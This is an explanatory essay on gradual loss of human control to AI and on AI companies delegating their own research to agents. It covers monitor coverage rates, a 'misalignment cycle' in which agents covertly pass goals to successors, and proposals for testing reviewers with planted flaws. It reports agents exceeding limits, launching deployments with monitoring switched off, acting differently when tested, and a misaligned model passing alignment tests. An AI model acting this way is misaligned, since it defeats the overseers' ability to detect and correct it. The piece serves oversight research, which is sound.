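Independent advice is promising in principle. Petrov's doubt came from his own understanding of how a war would start, and a president could similarly consult a team that works without the main system. But the advice must actually be independent. Suppose three analysts face the same choice as those in the trial, and their agents all favour one option. If each analyst follows her agent 86 per cent of the time, a majority will choose that option about 95 per cent of the time, so voting increases the agents' influence. If the agents favoured different options, people would at least have a disagreement to investigate. The trial gave each analyst only one agent, so it can't show how well this works.

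Another approach is to ask for fewer approvals and prepare each one better. Anthropic offers users of Claude Code a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan before it starts, instead of asking about every step. Users can edit the plan and interrupt the work later. Anthropic says that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy, but this preference doesn't show that they catch more mistakes that way. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how many mistakes approvers catch by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. For presidents, the equivalent is a realistic exercise in which some of the warnings and recommendations are false.

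Human judgment can also be less reliable than the AI system's. In the trial, 3 of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of another 11 who worked without one. The comparison is unfair to the 11, who had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, but it does show that people also make serious errors without AI. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, question the common assumption that scientists' evaluations of research ideas are a fixed standard for judging AI. If an expert's opinion changes from one month to the next, her disagreement with an AI system doesn't show that the system is wrong.

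The best role for an AI system can depend on which kind of error is worse. In a nuclear crisis, a country whose weapons can survive an attack risks far more from a mistaken launch than from a short delay. It could use AI to look for signs that a warning is false and give it no role in recommending a launch. A president who trusted the software too much would then tend to wait when she shouldn't, which is the safer mistake. This could still fail if the software found no signs of a false warning and she took that as proof that the attack was real.

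## How could many small delegations end in a permanent loss of human control?

A government could let humans make every nuclear decision while its people lost control of almost everything else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this might happen without any AI system scheming, seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals keep delegating a little more because they each benefit, until people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its potential, even if nobody died.

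### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI systems take over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
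4. Where an institution already rewards something that harms people, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures shape one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If enough of them fail together, people become powerless and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn a living, not because they care about the customer, and she can pay because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If machines did the work, most people would stop earning wages, and businesses would have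 much less reason to serve them.

This kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Even a dictator needs people to grow food and guard the prisons, and the guards can refuse an order.

### The pressure to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. Suppose ten freight companies each keep 5 per cent of revenue as profit. Nine let AI agents choose routes, suppliers and prices without approval, which saves enough for them to cut prices by 6 per cent. The tenth pays people to check every decision. It must either match the new price and lose money or keep its old price and lose customers, so it goes out of business even if its managers are right that the checks are wise.

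Other pressures also encourage delegation to AI. A company can copy an AI worker in moments, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay social security contributions and obey minimum wage laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Students who expect AI to read medical scans soon may choose other careers, which would leave hospitals short of radiologists and give them another reason to buy AI. Human skills could therefore become scarce before AI is good enough to replace them.

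These pressures vary. An electricity company with no local rivals can keep employing engineers without going bankrupt, and a regulator can require every freight company to keep the same checks. Countries are harder to regulate, because a government that refuses to automate its army or economy may fear falling behind one that automates.

### Growing richer while losing influence

People could lose control during a long boom. Suppose humans direct 99 per cent of an economy and AI-run companies direct the other 1 per cent. If the human part grows by 2 per cent a year and the AI part by 10 per cent, they will be the same size after about 61 years. By then the human part will have more than tripled, so most people may feel that things have gone well. After another 61 years, humans will direct only 1 per cent of the economy.

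Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, because people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens. Wages could also be misleading. In a simplified model they present, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Ten years of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that people's economic position was secure.

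*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even while entertainment cost almost nothing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to mass unemployment and then leaves people unable to afford to survive. It suggests that society would have to manage much of this risk after developers release their systems, by controlling how AI spreads and ensuring that people can meet their needs. Governments would have to do most of this work.

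### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade governments to fund schools and extend political rights. They compare a future AI-powered government with a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to its people. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, many governments could be in that position. Automated security forces would also remove the possibility of soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

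Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. It was already democratic when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals, and AI could remove that need as well.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas have needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and recommend material to one another could keep such an idea in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce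 similar behaviour in other companies' systems. This is evidence that machines can help preserve a pattern nobody designed, but only weak evidence that such a pattern could thrive without people, because human curiosity made Sydney famous.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state rescues a failing economy, or an alert public rescues a failing state, the rescue can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs them. If a later government stops paying its critics, they can't go on strike, because they have no jobs. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the government, as tobacco companies did for decades.

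The income would be safer if citizens owned shares in the AI companies directly, or if courts could force the government to pay. Both arrangements would still depend on someone enforcing the law, but the government couldn't withdraw the money at will. Some remedies therefore create a less dangerous dependence than others.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure than goals they care about. For example, an automated police force could reduce *reported* crime by discouraging complaints. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as society became more complex, they would have to automate the choice of measures too, and the system making it would pursue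 another measurable target. Investors would still own companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they were having an effect. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Christiano also described a faster way people could lose control. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave helpfully because helpfulness is a good way to get it. During a war or a natural disaster, many of these systems might fail or stop cooperating at once, and people would depend on them too heavily to recover. People could also lose control without a disaster, if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it. Christiano added that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

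He presents both stories as what could happen if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if researchers succeed.

Their economic story resembles the self-sustaining machine economy that Critch and Krueger imagined in 2020. Critch developed the idea in a 2021 post on multipolar failure and called it a *production web*. In his scenario, companies automate their management because automated managers negotiate faster. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, raw materials and manufacturing, trade increasingly with one another until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Board members and regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, but the products are excellent and the profits are high.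 The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch's story depends on governments failing to intervene in time. Kulveit and colleagues help explain why they might fail. The same companies would be paying the taxes, running government offices and shaping public opinion.

### How an economy could become prepotent

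The early production web isn't prepotent, because people could stop it if they all agreed to. They could refuse to buy its products, cut off its electricity and occupy its factories.

Three changes could take those options away. If the web came to supply everybody's food and medicine, stopping it suddenly would kill many of the people who tried. If it also made its own electricity and spare parts, strikes and boycotts would no longer affect it. And if automated police and armies protected its property, people couldn't shut it down by force. Those police might at first enforce ordinary property law for human owners.

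Once people had lost all these options, the economy would be prepotent if its effects on the Earth were large enough. Critch and Krueger would count this change as a deployment event even though no company had released a prepotent product.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about existential risk from AI, Christiano imagined that people had delegated work to 100 billion AI "employees". Anyone who wanted to reverse this would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be strong enough to stop them. Dependence alone would be a serious problem, but people could keep the AIs running while they rebuilt other ways to do the work. If the AIs could also overrule them, they would need the AIs' cooperation to rebuild.

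### What would make the loss permanent

Many losses of influence are temporary. In a preprint that offers definitions and conceptual analysis but no data, Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, delegation is not an existential catastrophe as long as people can still make effective decisions, replace the systems they use and change the arrangement. We can use the definition to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely such a loss is.

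Lost skills, a form of enfeeblement, are one obstacle to recovery. Suppose the grid company stops training engineers to balance the network by hand and loses a tenth of those who have the skill each year. Fewer than half will remain after seven years, and fewer than a tenth after 22. But the company can train new engineers, provided the AI agent keeps the power on in the meantime and lets them practise. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody can order the training, or if everyone who could teach the skill has gone and left no usable records.

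Some early evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that after clinics in Poland introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. It also doesn't show whether any loss of skill is permanent, since the doctors might recover with practice.

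*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to institutions. Suppose a government agency keeps moving its analysts from long-term planning to whichever crisis is in the news. The best planners leave, and eventually nobody remains who could judge whether an AI system's plan is any good. A legal right to challenge the plan is then of little use. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and were not estimated from real institutions, so they are no guide to actual dates. More usefully, Sahoo proposes that governments protect the budgets of long-term institutions from emergencies, and require people to deliberate on some important decisions even when an AI system could decide faster,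 so that they stay in practice.

Lost bargaining power is harder to restore than lost skill. Economic displacement takes away the leverage behind strikes and boycotts, which work only against employers who need workers and companies that need customers. People displaced this way may still get what they want through the law, but only while the people or machines that enforce the law continue to obey it.

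Dependence and lack of leverage reinforce each other. People who can't survive without a system can't credibly threaten to shut it down. Manual controls, food reserves and unrelated suppliers would make the threat more credible, but companies under competitive pressure have reason to get rid of all three.

The last safeguard is a way to revise the arrangement. If a law lets an AI system allocate water for five years, that authority expires unless people renew it. If the law has no end date, people have to repeal it to end that authority, which becomes harder if AI systems draft the laws, carry them out and advise the legislators. An expiry date helps only if the system stops when its authority runs out.

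### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition starts with people delegating key decisions to AI systems and includes consequences ranging from feeling disempowered to losing mental ability. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and 127 said they had expertise in this one.

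They estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Assuming governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five of them. Loss of human agency was not one of the five, so its average was between 5 and 10 per cent. Assuming they take no additional precautions, the average was at least 10 per cent for 18 risks.

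These estimates are for "catastrophic" outcomes, not specifically for a permanent loss of control. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least 100 billion dollars of damage, or a comparable harm to rights or institutions, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Society could recover from many such events. The estimates also cover only five years, while a gradual loss of control might take decades.

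The estimates could be too high or too low for other reasons. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. But they also suspect that a catastrophic security failure is easier to imagine than a slow, catastrophic social change, which could have lowered the estimate for loss of agency.

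The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, particularly for risks with no historical precedent. Power centralisation, a related risk in which AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, had an average estimate of 18 per cent without additional precautions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that average was 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, but individual answers can vary much more widely. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk.

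### Could good AI advisers prevent it?

AI systems that really served their users could warn them if delegation was leading to a loss of control. A voter could ask her AI adviser whether a new law would leave her powerless in 30 years. The managers of the ten freight companies could use their advisers to work out an agreement to keep human checks and to monitor one another's compliance cheaply. People have often failed to cooperate because they didn't understand a problem or because negotiating was too difficult, and good advisers would help with both. If people understood the consequences and still chose to delegate, it would be odd to say they had lost control.

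This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment would not be enough. The best reply is that people can understand a trap and still be unable to escape it. An honest adviser could tell the owner of a freight company that competition will leave every owner worse off, and then correctly advise her to delegate anyway, because refusing alone would bankrupt her. An agreement would help only if someone could enforce it, and enforcement is hardest between countries.

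The reply doesn't show that cooperation would fail. The timing of the warnings matters a lot, because voters who hear them while governments still need workers and soldiers can insist on protections that later voters might be unable to win. AI advisers may also fail to give the warnings if their developers train them to please users.

### Could owners and voters change course?

People can keep power and rights without working. Shareholders control companies that employ other people, and retired people vote, own property and receive a great deal of attention from politicians. But retired people live in a society that runs on other people's work, and those workers have reasons to protect the rights of the retired. They expect to grow old themselves, and the police and soldiers among them have parents. No state has yet been able to function without needing anyone, so it is unknown whether people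 would keep their rights under one that could.

People might also resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the problem and ignoring feedback that would slow it down. In his view, they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies usually respond to new technology. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or elect a government that restricts it, years before it could replace them. Jedlička calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a *social singularity*.

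Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but his criticism is not entirely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and regulation, and they give reasons to expect each to become weaker. They don't show that these would weaken faster than opposition grew. Jedlička doesn't predict a good outcome either, since he thinks the reaction to AI could be very disruptive. Countries might also respond differently from one another. Christiano expected that some states would "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily, which would put pressure on them to start again.

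### Didn't people survive earlier automation?

Machines have taken over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, but people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and workers' share of American national income has stayed close to 60 per cent. Past predictions of permanent mass unemployment were wrong, and this is the best historical evidence against gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this requires such jobs to exist. A calculator does sums, but a person decides which sums to do and what the answers mean. If AI can do that too, and can learn new jobs as fast as people invent them, workers will have no other work to move to. We can't predict from earlier machines whether this will happen, because none of them could replace human thinking in general.

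Even then, people might keep some important work for a long time. Customers may prefer human nurses, and laws may require human judges. A few essential workers can have a lot of leverage, as air traffic controllers do when they threaten to ground a country's flights. But employers have an especially strong reason to automate a job that gives a few people so much power over them.

### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

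People who lost control might still live long and pleasant lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples use modern technology to make remarkable work, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues say a similar future for human culture as a whole is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Under Critch and Krueger's narrow definition, such a future would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out.

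Losing control still removes a protection, because people with no influence over land, energy or the atmosphere can't prevent a later decision that makes the Earth uninhabitable, even if nothing forces anyone to make that decision. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is a plausible result. To establish that, they would have to explain why the machine economy would take what people need, and why no group of people would survive anywhere. The human fragility argument supports their claim mainly if that economy never stops expanding. Whether a comfortable life without control is itself a catastrophe depends on values and can't be settled by measurement.

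### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of the other disputes depend on facts that researchers could measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. The table adds some tests of the objections.

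| Question | Possible measurement | Result that would support the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Does competition punish human oversight? | Compare similar companies with and without human checks | Companies with checks lose customers or close |
| Will people find new work? | Follow the jobs and pay of workers whom AI replaces | AI takes over the new jobs too |
| Do people lose skills for good? | Test them without AI, then retest after a period of practice | Their skills do not return |
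| Can an institution take a task back? | Run the service without AI for a day | The service fails, or staff cannot complete the drill |
| Would aligned AI systems warn people? | Offer users choices that help now but weaken them later | Advisers stay silent, or users ignore them |

Some of these measurements could give a warning in time to act. A grid company can find out this year whether its engineers could run the network by hand, and train more if they couldn't. Workers' share of national income is a less useful warning, because it might not fall much until people had lost much of their bargaining power. Nobody can test in advance whether a government that needs none of its citizens would keep respecting their rights, so a country that wants to be safe would have to keep its government partly dependent on its citizens, or find another way to make it obey them.

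## How far have AI companies delegated decisions about building AI?

A gradual loss of control through many delegations is easier to study in AI companies than in a whole economy, because some of these companies publish figures on how much of their own work they give to AI agents. Delegation also matters more in AI companies than in most other places, because an AI system that can design better AI systems is on the way to technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the world's best scientists and engineers. This autonomy might make the system unstoppable. An agent's mistake in training a model can also spread to every hospital and electricity company that buys the model.

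In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted that the most advanced AI systems would run first inside the companies that develop them. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues introduced the term *handoff* for when these companies delegate their research and development to AI agents. They consider handoff complete when no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. They divide handoff into execution, review and decision-making, and decision-making into direction-setting and authorisation.

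| Component | What agents would take over | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Writing code, preparing training data, running experiments | Agents do most of it |
| Review | Checking other agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour | Agents do most of the monitoring, and people examine a small selection |
| Direction-setting | Choosing research questions and experiments | People set priorities, but agents design some experiments |
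| Authorisation | Approving large training runs, releases or weaker oversight | People decide |

Six months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* had used "AI Handoff" more narrowly, to mean people handing significant decision-making power to AI systems. That kind of handoff has barely begun, although handoff in the broader sense is well advanced.

### How much of the work agents do

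According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code the company was adding to its codebase in November 2026. Claude's share of the thinking could be smaller, because code counts as Claude's even when a programmer told it exactly what to write and rejected four attempts before accepting the fifth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the engineering of a model, such as writing code and overseeing the training, from the research behind it, and the share of code describes only the engineering.

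Anthropic also rates its research and development on a scale from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works with full autonomy. At level 3, agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At level 4, Claude "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic puts over 90 per cent of the work it measured at level 3 or above, and none at level 5. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

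Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26 per cent figure that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions, but the figure doesn't support that. People still approve the output at level 4, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work without leading any decisions about what to release. Later in the same report, they say that people still make these decisions.

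OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used less agent time than human time before June, but by mid-August used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. By November the ratio was 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, spread over many agents working at once, including agents started by other agents. The ratio counts this time whether or not the agents complete their tasks.

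How often agents succeed, and with how much help, is more informative. Their success rate generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome couldn't be determined.

The companies report all these figures themselves, and each has chosen its own measures, so they can't be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI.

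### How little reaches a human safety reviewer

Companies use AI monitors to check their agents' activity and flag anything that looks harmful, and people then examine some of the flags. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that its monitors escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of internal coding sessions.

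Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts (records of what an agent did), so they work it out from two numbers that it does publish. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, which is one or two in every thousand. The total must therefore be between

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002}=50\text{ million}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{100{,}000}{0.001}=100\text{ million}.$$

People examine about 50 a week, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags. That is about one flag in 2,000, and between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent of the total of 50 million to 100 million.

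This covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and only the people who look for dangerous behaviour. It leaves out other human checking, such as a programmer reading Claude's code before accepting it or a researcher stopping an agent that has misunderstood her. People do a lot of that kind of checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slowest part of the process at Anthropic, which could hardly have happened if people had stopped reviewing code.

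Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts is not alarming in itself, since a pollster can learn a good deal about a country by asking a thousand people chosen at random. But Anthropic's reviewers see transcripts that a monitor has already found suspicious. If an agent sabotaged ten experiments in a week and the monitors noticed nothing, fifty reviews of other transcripts would almost certainly not reveal it. The 0.0001 per cent figure does not measure how often the monitors miss sabotage.

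### Who sets the direction and gives the approval

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its data on how agents are used is consistent with this, since very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The company also described a case in which people used that authority. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline. People could still restrict a particular model, but the restriction barely reduced the total amount of training.

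Human control is less clear over direction-setting than over authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues mention an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and "the only meaningful role a human played" was setting the direction. But they define direction-setting to include choosing experiments, so the agents had taken over part of it, while the human still chose what to find out.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect to complete the handoff to AI between 2027 and 2028. The OpenAI document they cite is more cautious. It describes a researcher that would work under human supervision, and in it the company says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. A system could choose its own questions while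 people kept control of its budget and every release.

### Why people become the slowest step

Companies may hand over more decisions even if nobody there thinks it wise, because human work takes up a larger share of development time as the rest speeds up. Suppose that developing a new model takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and testing and 20 on human review and decisions. If agents do the coding and testing ten times faster, the total falls to 28 days, and human work accounts for 71 per cent of it. Making the agents a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only about another week.

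In general, if a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With $f=0.8$, this can never exceed 5, however fast the agents are. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit in a 1967 paper about computer processors.

The temptation to hand human work to agents grows as they speed up everything else. At the beginning, handing over half of the human work to agents that do it ten times faster would have saved 9 days out of 100. Once the agents have sped up the rest, it saves 9 days out of 28. That is over three times as large a share of the schedule, even though the reviewers are no slower than before and their checks are just as valuable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions consist of around 80 per cent waiting for human input. Companies that believe an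 early lead could become permanent will find such delays hard to accept.

The argument works only where people are the bottleneck. If the next experiment has to wait two weeks for computer chips, removing a two-day review may save no time. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. People could similarly overestimate the gains from faster coding. Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, models how other work limits what a company gains from faster coding, though not all of his colleagues agree with him. If non-coding work takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs a fixed amount of it, even instant coding can only double her output.

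### Has AI made AI research faster?

METR, a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On 5 November 2026 it published its findings, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most precise evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

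METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, 0.8 of that increase would come from AI, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

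There are good reasons to treat the doubling as provisional. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it may hold only for well-specified tasks that software can grade, while much research involves messier problems. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the last year look fast. One year is also a short record for a claim about sustained acceleration. METR also says its estimate could be too low if agents go on to automate more research tasks.

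Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, but they could still be compatible with its own estimate. If AI made 55 per cent of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast overall.

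Outsiders can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an explanation of what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

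Despite those limits, the outside assessment improved on the company's account. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later compared the public version of that report with non-public data and found that it "understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

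A company could double the pace of its research with humans still making every important decision. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up there comes mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. McCandlish likewise reports METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. But as research speeds up, each decision left to humans takes up a larger share of the schedule, which increases the pressure to delegate it.

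### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues' main worry is that a misaligned agent could help to build a successor that is also misaligned and more capable, which would then do the same again. They call this a *misalignment cycle*. It needs five things to be true:

1. **Access.** A company lets an AI agent train or test its successor, with enough freedom to affect the result.
2. **Misalignment.** The agent's goals differ from the company's.
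3. **Transmission.** The agent can give its successor those goals, for example by altering the training data.
4. **Concealment.** Neither the monitors nor the staff notice in time.
5. **Repetition.** The company gives the successor the same job, and the successor is better at all of this.

The premise about access has the best support. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents already generate and filter training data, supply some of the reward signals that shape a model's behaviour, and analyse safety test results.

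The evidence for misalignment is mixed. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes an agent inclined to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue goals its developer doesn't share. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents will exceed their limits to finish a task, but an agent can do that without any plans for the next model.

The weakest step in this scenario is the agent passing its goals to its successor. Developers have no reliable way to give a model exactly the goals they intend, which is why alignment remains unsolved. An agent that wanted its successor to share its goals would face the same problem, and would have to solve it in secret with less control over the training. If its interference gave the successor different goals from its own, the agent would gain nothing, but people would be little better off because the successor would still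 be misaligned. Planting a hidden instruction in a model may also be easier than shaping all of its goals.

Concealment looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's normal models. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues write that some of OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with the monitoring switched off.

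The cycle requires each generation to pass on its goals unnoticed. If each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of five successes in a row would be about one in three. Developers who detected the goals once could go back to an earlier model, provided they knew which one didn't have them and still had people able to train from it. But one success would be enough if the second model could already cause a catastrophe.

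In another version of the argument, no AI deliberately conceals its misalignment or passes it on to its successors. Anthropic describes a scenario, quoted in The Decoder, in which rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Suppose an AI grader slightly prefers confident answers to accurate ones. The model it trains becomes overconfident and then grades the next one. If 1 per cent of answers are misleading at first and the share grows by a fifth with each generation, it passes 6 per cent after ten generations. This drift is easier to stop than deliberate scheming, because a set of questions with answers that people have checked independently would reveal it.

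### Testing the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a standard for reporting how AI companies delegate decisions about building AI to AI systems. Their proposed measures would track whether people could still catch a problem and whether they still make the important decisions, while most existing statistics count how much agents do.

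One proposal is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, its monitors flag 900, and people independently find 20 of the other 100. Then 80 have escaped, a miss rate of 8 per cent. This test would show whether the few human reviews happen in the right places, which the 0.0001 per cent figure can't.

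As Pistillo and colleagues word it, the test counts a flaw as caught once a monitor flags it, even if nobody acts on the flag. If nobody opened half of the 900 flags, 450 flaws could remain in the code while the reported miss rate stayed at 8 per cent. A better test would follow each flaw until someone fixed it. The real miss rate is also probably higher than the reported one, because the test includes only the kinds of flaws that the testers thought of, and reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual.

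Anthropic and OpenAI have done part of this by letting outside groups test their monitors, but neither has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test monitors at both companies. METR also lists two three-week attacks on the companies' monitoring, both of which found new vulnerabilities. Its staff attacked Anthropic's in March 2026 and, with a Redwood Research employee, OpenAI's in October. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

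### Measuring the delay

Another proposal is to report how long it takes to flag a problem after an agent acts, then to start reviewing it, and then to fix it. In a September 2026 incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 900 actions. Most of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

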